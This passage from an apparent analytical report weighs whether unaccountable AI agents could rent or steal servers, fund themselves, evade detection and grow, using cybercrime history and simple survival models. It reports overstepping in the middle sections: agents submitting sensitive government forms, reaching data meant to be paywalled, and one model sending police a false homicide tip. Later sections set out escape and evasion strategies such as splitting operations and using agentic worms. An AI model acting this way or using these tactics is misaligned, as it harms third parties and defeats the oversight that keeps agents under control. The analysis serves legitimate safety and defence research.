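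Anthropic found that incident and two others by searching about 141,000 records of tests, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed a fourth incident from January, which staff found only in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of some 481 million records, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The first search is another example of detection bias, and Anthropic could correct the omission only because it had kept the records.

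### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed further cases that it considers much less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models running commands on an outside server, reaching data that was supposed to require a fee or an access code, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects.

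In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model used a form that anyone could fill in to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It's debatable whether this counts as acting without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

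The police website's spam filter caught the tip, so it never reached investigators. But the police did not learn that an AI model had written it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring will catch such behaviour.

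### Somebody answered for every agent

None of these incidents involved a fully unaccountable agent. Each agent belonged to a company, research team or government institute that controlled its machines or model access and could stop it by ending the run. The agents didn't have to pay for the computing they ran on. When they used outside services, they mostly relied on free accounts, exposed logins and machines that other people were renting, so the incidents provide very little evidence about how an agent would fare against a bank or a cloud provider's billing department.

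The agents also had different aims from an agent trying to stay online. Most were trying to finish an assigned task, often with safeguards switched off for the test, and some had been told that the systems around them were simulated. An agent trying to stay online might take more care to avoid attention, but it might also do much worse once it had to find its own money and servers.

In some cases, the agents left obvious traces that let victims or outsiders identify their owner. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. In September 2026, an outside group called the Nightingale Collective reported about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as coming from OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Philadelphia police had no such clue about the false tip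 in their records, and learned where it came from only because Anthropic searched its own records and told them.

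## What does the record imply for AI agents with no accountable human?

No known agent has yet had to find its own servers and money with nobody answering for it. Predictions about how one would fare therefore rest partly on how criminals have fared, and AI safety researchers disagree about them. People in this debate often defend different claims:

- Brief access: an agent gets a server or two and runs for hours or days.
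- Lasting survival: the agent or its copies keep running for months while people try to remove them.
- Growth to a dangerous size: the copies control enough computing or money to do harm on the scale of a large company or a state.

The cybercrime record more or less establishes that an AI agent with no accountable human could briefly get access to servers, because people using false names have rented them even from the largest cloud companies. The serious disagreement is about whether such an agent could survive and grow.

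### Could people shut out a rogue agent?

Some argue that a self-funding agent could become impossible to remove. If renting a GPU costs, say, $1 an hour, an agent that reliably earns more than that can pay for its own GPU and save up for another, and each copy can do the same until they run out of customers or chips. If the agent's model is public, nobody can delete every copy, and one can sit unused on a private computer until something restarts it. People would have to find every copy to remove the agent, because a single surviving copy would be enough for it to continue. Proponents accept that early agents might adapt poorly, and that people could stop them if they caused enough disruption.

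Sceptics reply that such agents would be "operating at the fringes of human society", as a comment quoted in *How do you shut down an escaped model?* puts it. The agents would have to spend much of their effort avoiding detection, and they would have far less computing power than the AI companies, whose models would keep improving. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would also have to fool the police and everyone they did business with. The sceptics think a superintelligent AI could do all of this.

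This reply is much stronger against growth than against survival. Bulletproof hosts also live at the fringes, and MaxiDed lasted seven years there.

Some sceptics concede that it is hard to stop an agent from making money through online crime, but think it is fairly easy to stop the agent from spending that money on computing. Others reply that identity checks on chip rental are too weak. One participant reported renting 24 H100s the previous week without any identity check. That is about 3% of the threshold in the American chip rule of November 2026. This is a single anecdote, and the renter still had to pay somehow, perhaps through a bank that knew who they were. The report is plausible, though, because the law rarely requires such checks.

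The two sides disagree less than they seem to. One person who argued that rogue agents would be hard to eliminate did not expect them to get even 5% of the world's GPUs, and thought the agents' position would worsen as companies handled newer chips more carefully.

### How agents differ from criminals

For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. One experienced investigator called the comparison with human attackers "more restrictive than helpful". Human attackers have budgets, legal worries, colleagues and political loyalties, which help investigators guess what they will do next. A rogue agent might have none of these, and its goals might make no sense to the people looking for it.

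That objection applies more to an agent's goals than to its means. Whatever its goals, an agent needs a machine to run on and a way to pay for or steal it, and the cybercrime record covers those needs.

Criminals have several advantages over an AI agent with no accountable human. They have bodies, so they can appear on a video call, collect a parcel or visit a bank. They have real documents, and associates who can let them use their names. They can also live in a country that won't extradite them, as the men accused of running Media Land apparently do. Such a country is less useful to an agent, because its safety depends on who controls its servers. An agent could hire people to do what it can't, and Qu and colleagues point to a website where agents already hire humans for physical tasks. But these helpers can be arrested, as Christina Chapman was, and may cheat an employer that can't go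 to court.

Agents have an advantage over humans in labour because they can work around the clock, wait for months without giving up and run as many copies as they can find computing power for. People interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues discussed an agent that was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours straight. Such behaviour would give an agent away today, but the interviewees expected future agents to keep human hours.

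Prison can't deter an AI agent, so some of the methods that succeeded against cybercrime may not work against agents. If court sentences and police adverts limited denial-of-service attacks, they did so by frightening people. Fear can still influence the people an agent depends on, including hired helpers and staff at hosting companies and payment processors.

Arresting an operator can also leave a criminal business with nobody to run it. An agent with many copies doesn't depend on a human operator in this way, but copies that share one wallet or one account with a model provider can all stop at once if they lose it.

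### The boring part of cybercrime

Running criminal infrastructure takes a lot of dull work. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, draws on eleven interviews with people who ran booters and posts from cybercrime forums. The interviewees spent most of their time on upkeep, such as renting and configuring servers, moving them when a host closed the account, and dealing with customers. The largest booters ran dozens of servers. Competent server managers were scarce, and a booter could quickly lose its reputation when one left.

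The job also brought little money or respect. Some forum moderators earned about $20 a month, and people who ran booters grew tired of the work. One forum user wrote, "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it". According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, people leave cybercrime far more often because of burnout than because of the justice system.

Collier and colleagues therefore suggest that police should try to make the work even more tedious. Even if a site soon reappears after a takedown, somebody has to set everything up again, and after enough repetitions that person may quit. This tactic would do little against an AI agent, which doesn't get bored.

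Criminals had not automated the work, partly because many lacked the technical skill. AI agents could supply that skill, since they were already good at choosing servers in AISI's 2025 tests. Automation would then remove the shortage of server managers, and human patience would no longer be a limit. But a new server would still need a host that accepts the customer and a payment that goes through. A criminal business would also have to win back its customers. Seized booters usually came back quickly but without most of their visitors, and restoring them faster would probably not have prevented that.

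In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels for signs that criminals were already using AI agents to set up servers, manage botnets or cash out money. They consider this work a key barrier to the growth of cybercrime. They found almost no discussion of such agents, though criminals were using AI for spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. If many people had been using agents this way, the researchers would have expected guides and paid services to have appeared by then.

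The more professional criminals may not discuss their methods on these forums. The posts the study quotes also date from no later than the end of 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. The study is good evidence that automation had not transformed ordinary cybercrime by then, but weak evidence about what an agent could do now.

### How many attempts does it take to keep going?

A simple model shows what cheap labour changes. Suppose an operation wants to keep N servers running and loses a fraction h of them each day. It has to replace Nh servers a day. If a share p of its attempts to get a server succeeds, each replacement takes 1/p attempts on average, so:

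attempts per day = Nh / p

If an operation loses 20% of its servers each day (h = 0.2) and a quarter of its attempts to replace them succeed (p = 0.25), one with ten servers loses two a day and needs eight attempts to replace them, while one with 1,000 servers loses 200 and needs 800 attempts.

Both numbers vary widely in practice. MaxiDed's customers lost 19% of their servers early, which is about 0.7% a day over 31 days, the median lease for the riskiest servers. Booters' PayPal accounts lasted three days on average once researchers began reporting them, so about a third were lost each day. The table applies both rates to servers, although the PayPal figure comes from payment accounts. Nobody knows the true pass rate in either case.

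| Assumptions | Lost per day (h) | Pass rate (p) | Attempts a day for 10 servers | Attempts a day for 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 20% | 25% | 8 | 800 |
| Stricter checks at sign-up | 20% | 5% | 40 | 4,000 |
| Losses as low as MaxiDed's | 0.7% | 25% | 0.3 | 28 |
| Losses as high as the booters' PayPal accounts | 33% | 25% | 13 | 1,300 |

If each attempt takes a person 15 minutes, the 800 attempts in the basic example take 200 hours, a full day's work for 25 people. An agent could do that work without hiring anyone. If each attempt also uses $3 of materials, replacements cost $2.40 per server per day whether the agent runs ten servers or 1,000. So if labour and materials were the only limits, an agent that could afford ten servers could afford 1,000.

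### Why large operations are easier to spot

A large operation makes more attempts, and those attempts tend to resemble each other. Copies of one agent may favour the same cloud provider, register similar web domains and make the same writing mistakes. Bollinger and colleagues include such habits among 12 kinds of evidence that could reveal a rogue agent, and rate them moderately useful and moderately easy to detect.

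Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a pattern that lets investigators find and close every account. The chance of discovery on a given day is then:

1 − 0.999^(attempts that day)

This is 0.8% for the operation with ten servers and eight attempts a day, which lasts about four months on average, and 55% for the one with 1,000 servers and 800 attempts, which lasts less than two days. The model now includes a limit on scale, even though the large operation pays no more per server.

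The result depends heavily on the assumed 1 in 1,000 chance, which nobody has measured. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the large operation would also last about four months. The chance may be very low for free accounts, since PurpleUrchin's operators opened thousands of them over three years before anyone exposed the operation. Somebody is more likely to read an application to rent hundreds of GPUs, so the chance there is probably much higher.

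The model also assumes that one discovery exposes everything. If the 1,000 servers were split into 100 equal groups with nothing in common, the operation would lose only ten servers per discovery. It would be hard for copies of the same agent to have nothing in common, but the companies looking for them may not share what they know. For years, the companies that removed phishing sites did not share their lists with each other.

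With the same numbers, a modest improvement in sign-up checks is enough to turn growth into decline. If every copy runs on its own server and tries once a day to start another, the population grows by p − h, or 5% a day, and goes from ten copies to 1,000 in about three months. If better checks cut the pass rate from 25% to 15%, the population shrinks by 5% a day instead.

Even a growing population has to survive a risky period while it is still small. Reaching 1,000 copies takes about 19,800 attempts in total. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the operation, the population will almost certainly fail before it reaches that size. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 per attempt, it has an 82% chance of reaching 1,000 copies.

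### Can an agent earn its keep?

An agent that rents its servers also has to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues say its expected income must at least cover its spending on its model, servers, software tools, payment fees and failed attempts. They cite a report of an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and an AI system that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and that running cost would have about $32 a week left. Replacing one server at the rate in the basic example would cost another $17, leaving about $15 for rent and everything else.

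The two figures come from different systems, so this is only a rough guide. In a test based on real freelance projects, the leading agents completed 2.5% of the jobs. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but better agents also mean stronger competition for the same work.

*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 essay, argues that a lone agent would fail because an established firm can start another AI worker for less than the agent needs to keep itself running, and so can always undercut it. Turning to crime would not help, it says, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would have the same advantages. Hughes and colleagues found early signs of such competition among forum users, one of whom complained that people using AI to write code had made freelance web development unprofitable. The researchers also expect automated criminals to fight each other for hijacked machines,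 hosting and customers.

Competition limits the growth of an agent population more than the survival of a single agent. A large population needs a steady income in a crowded market, while a single agent might cover its expenses with savings, donations or an occasional job. An agent that steals computing can also stay in business at prices that would bankrupt a competitor that pays for it.

### Who could switch it off?

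An agent that doesn't run its own model is easier to copy than one that does, but it depends on more companies. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay, considers agents whose instructions and memories fit in text files of about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent can copy itself in about a second, whereas an agent that runs its own large model may have to copy a terabyte of weights. But each copy needs a host and access to somebody else's model. The essay suggests four ways to stop it: the host can shut down the server, the model provider can refuse its requests, financial companies can cut off its money, and security researchers can exploit flaws in its software.

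Someone has to notice an agent before anyone can shut it down. If it does no visible harm, it looks much like any other web program that uses an AI model. The essay predicts that shutting down such agents will range from simple to very difficult, and it compares their likely harm to that of computer viruses.

Bollinger and colleagues think the best place to look for rogue AI is the traffic to companies that run AI models, because only a few cloud providers can run the most capable ones. These providers can see a great deal, but they are mostly not the organisations watching for rogue AI. An agent could avoid them by running a public model itself, but a large model needs many GPUs. Just loading a 10-terabyte model, for example, would fill the memory of 125 H100s.

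*How do you shut down an escaped model?* asks whether Amazon would act if someone reported a rogue AI on its servers, and whether it would have the legal right. Cloud contracts such as Google's give the provider that right when a customer breaks the rules. But a provider may have no clear reason to act against an agent that pays its bills, harms nobody and uses an account with the owner's consent, since running an AI agent is not in itself a crime. The Dutch hosting company's records suggest that a stranger's report may achieve little unless the stranger can cause trouble for the host.

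### Would rogue agents get much of the world's computing?

One sceptic forecast in 2026 that rogue agents will never control more than about 1% of the computing used to run AI models. The sceptic argues that the most capable models need expensive chips, which their owners can rent out profitably. Those owners will notice if an intruder is using a chip, and they can defend it with better AI models than the intruder has. The sceptic allows for exceptions, such as AI companies neglecting their own security or governments preventing them from using their best models for defence.

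Critics object that this reasoning pays too little attention to the theft of computing power from ordinary computers. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, the post that prompted the forecast, discusses research on AI programs that spread by breaking into one machine after another. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built such a program and tested it on an experimental network (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). These programs use small models that many ordinary machines can run, so they don't need the best-guarded chips. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that a small model copied itself from machine to machine, but notes that the most capable models may need specialised equipment and much more hardware.

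The critics also doubt that defenders will be as careful as the forecast assumes. One security worker estimated that two out of three companies could not hold off a moderately skilled attacker for more than a few weeks. The worker acknowledged mostly seeing companies that have already been hacked, but even METR, which specialises in testing AI, took weeks to notice that thieves were using its key.

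A 1% ceiling would still allow many agents. If AI companies and their customers ran models on ten million chips like the H100, 1% would be 100,000 chips, enough to run 12,500 copies of a model that needs eight chips. The forecast could therefore be right even if rogue agents survived for years and did considerable damage.

No cloud fraud in the criminal record comes close to that size. The largest here is Ho Jun Jia's, with a $5.2 million bill at AWS. At $1 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 2,400 GPUs for three months, enough to run 300 copies of the same model.
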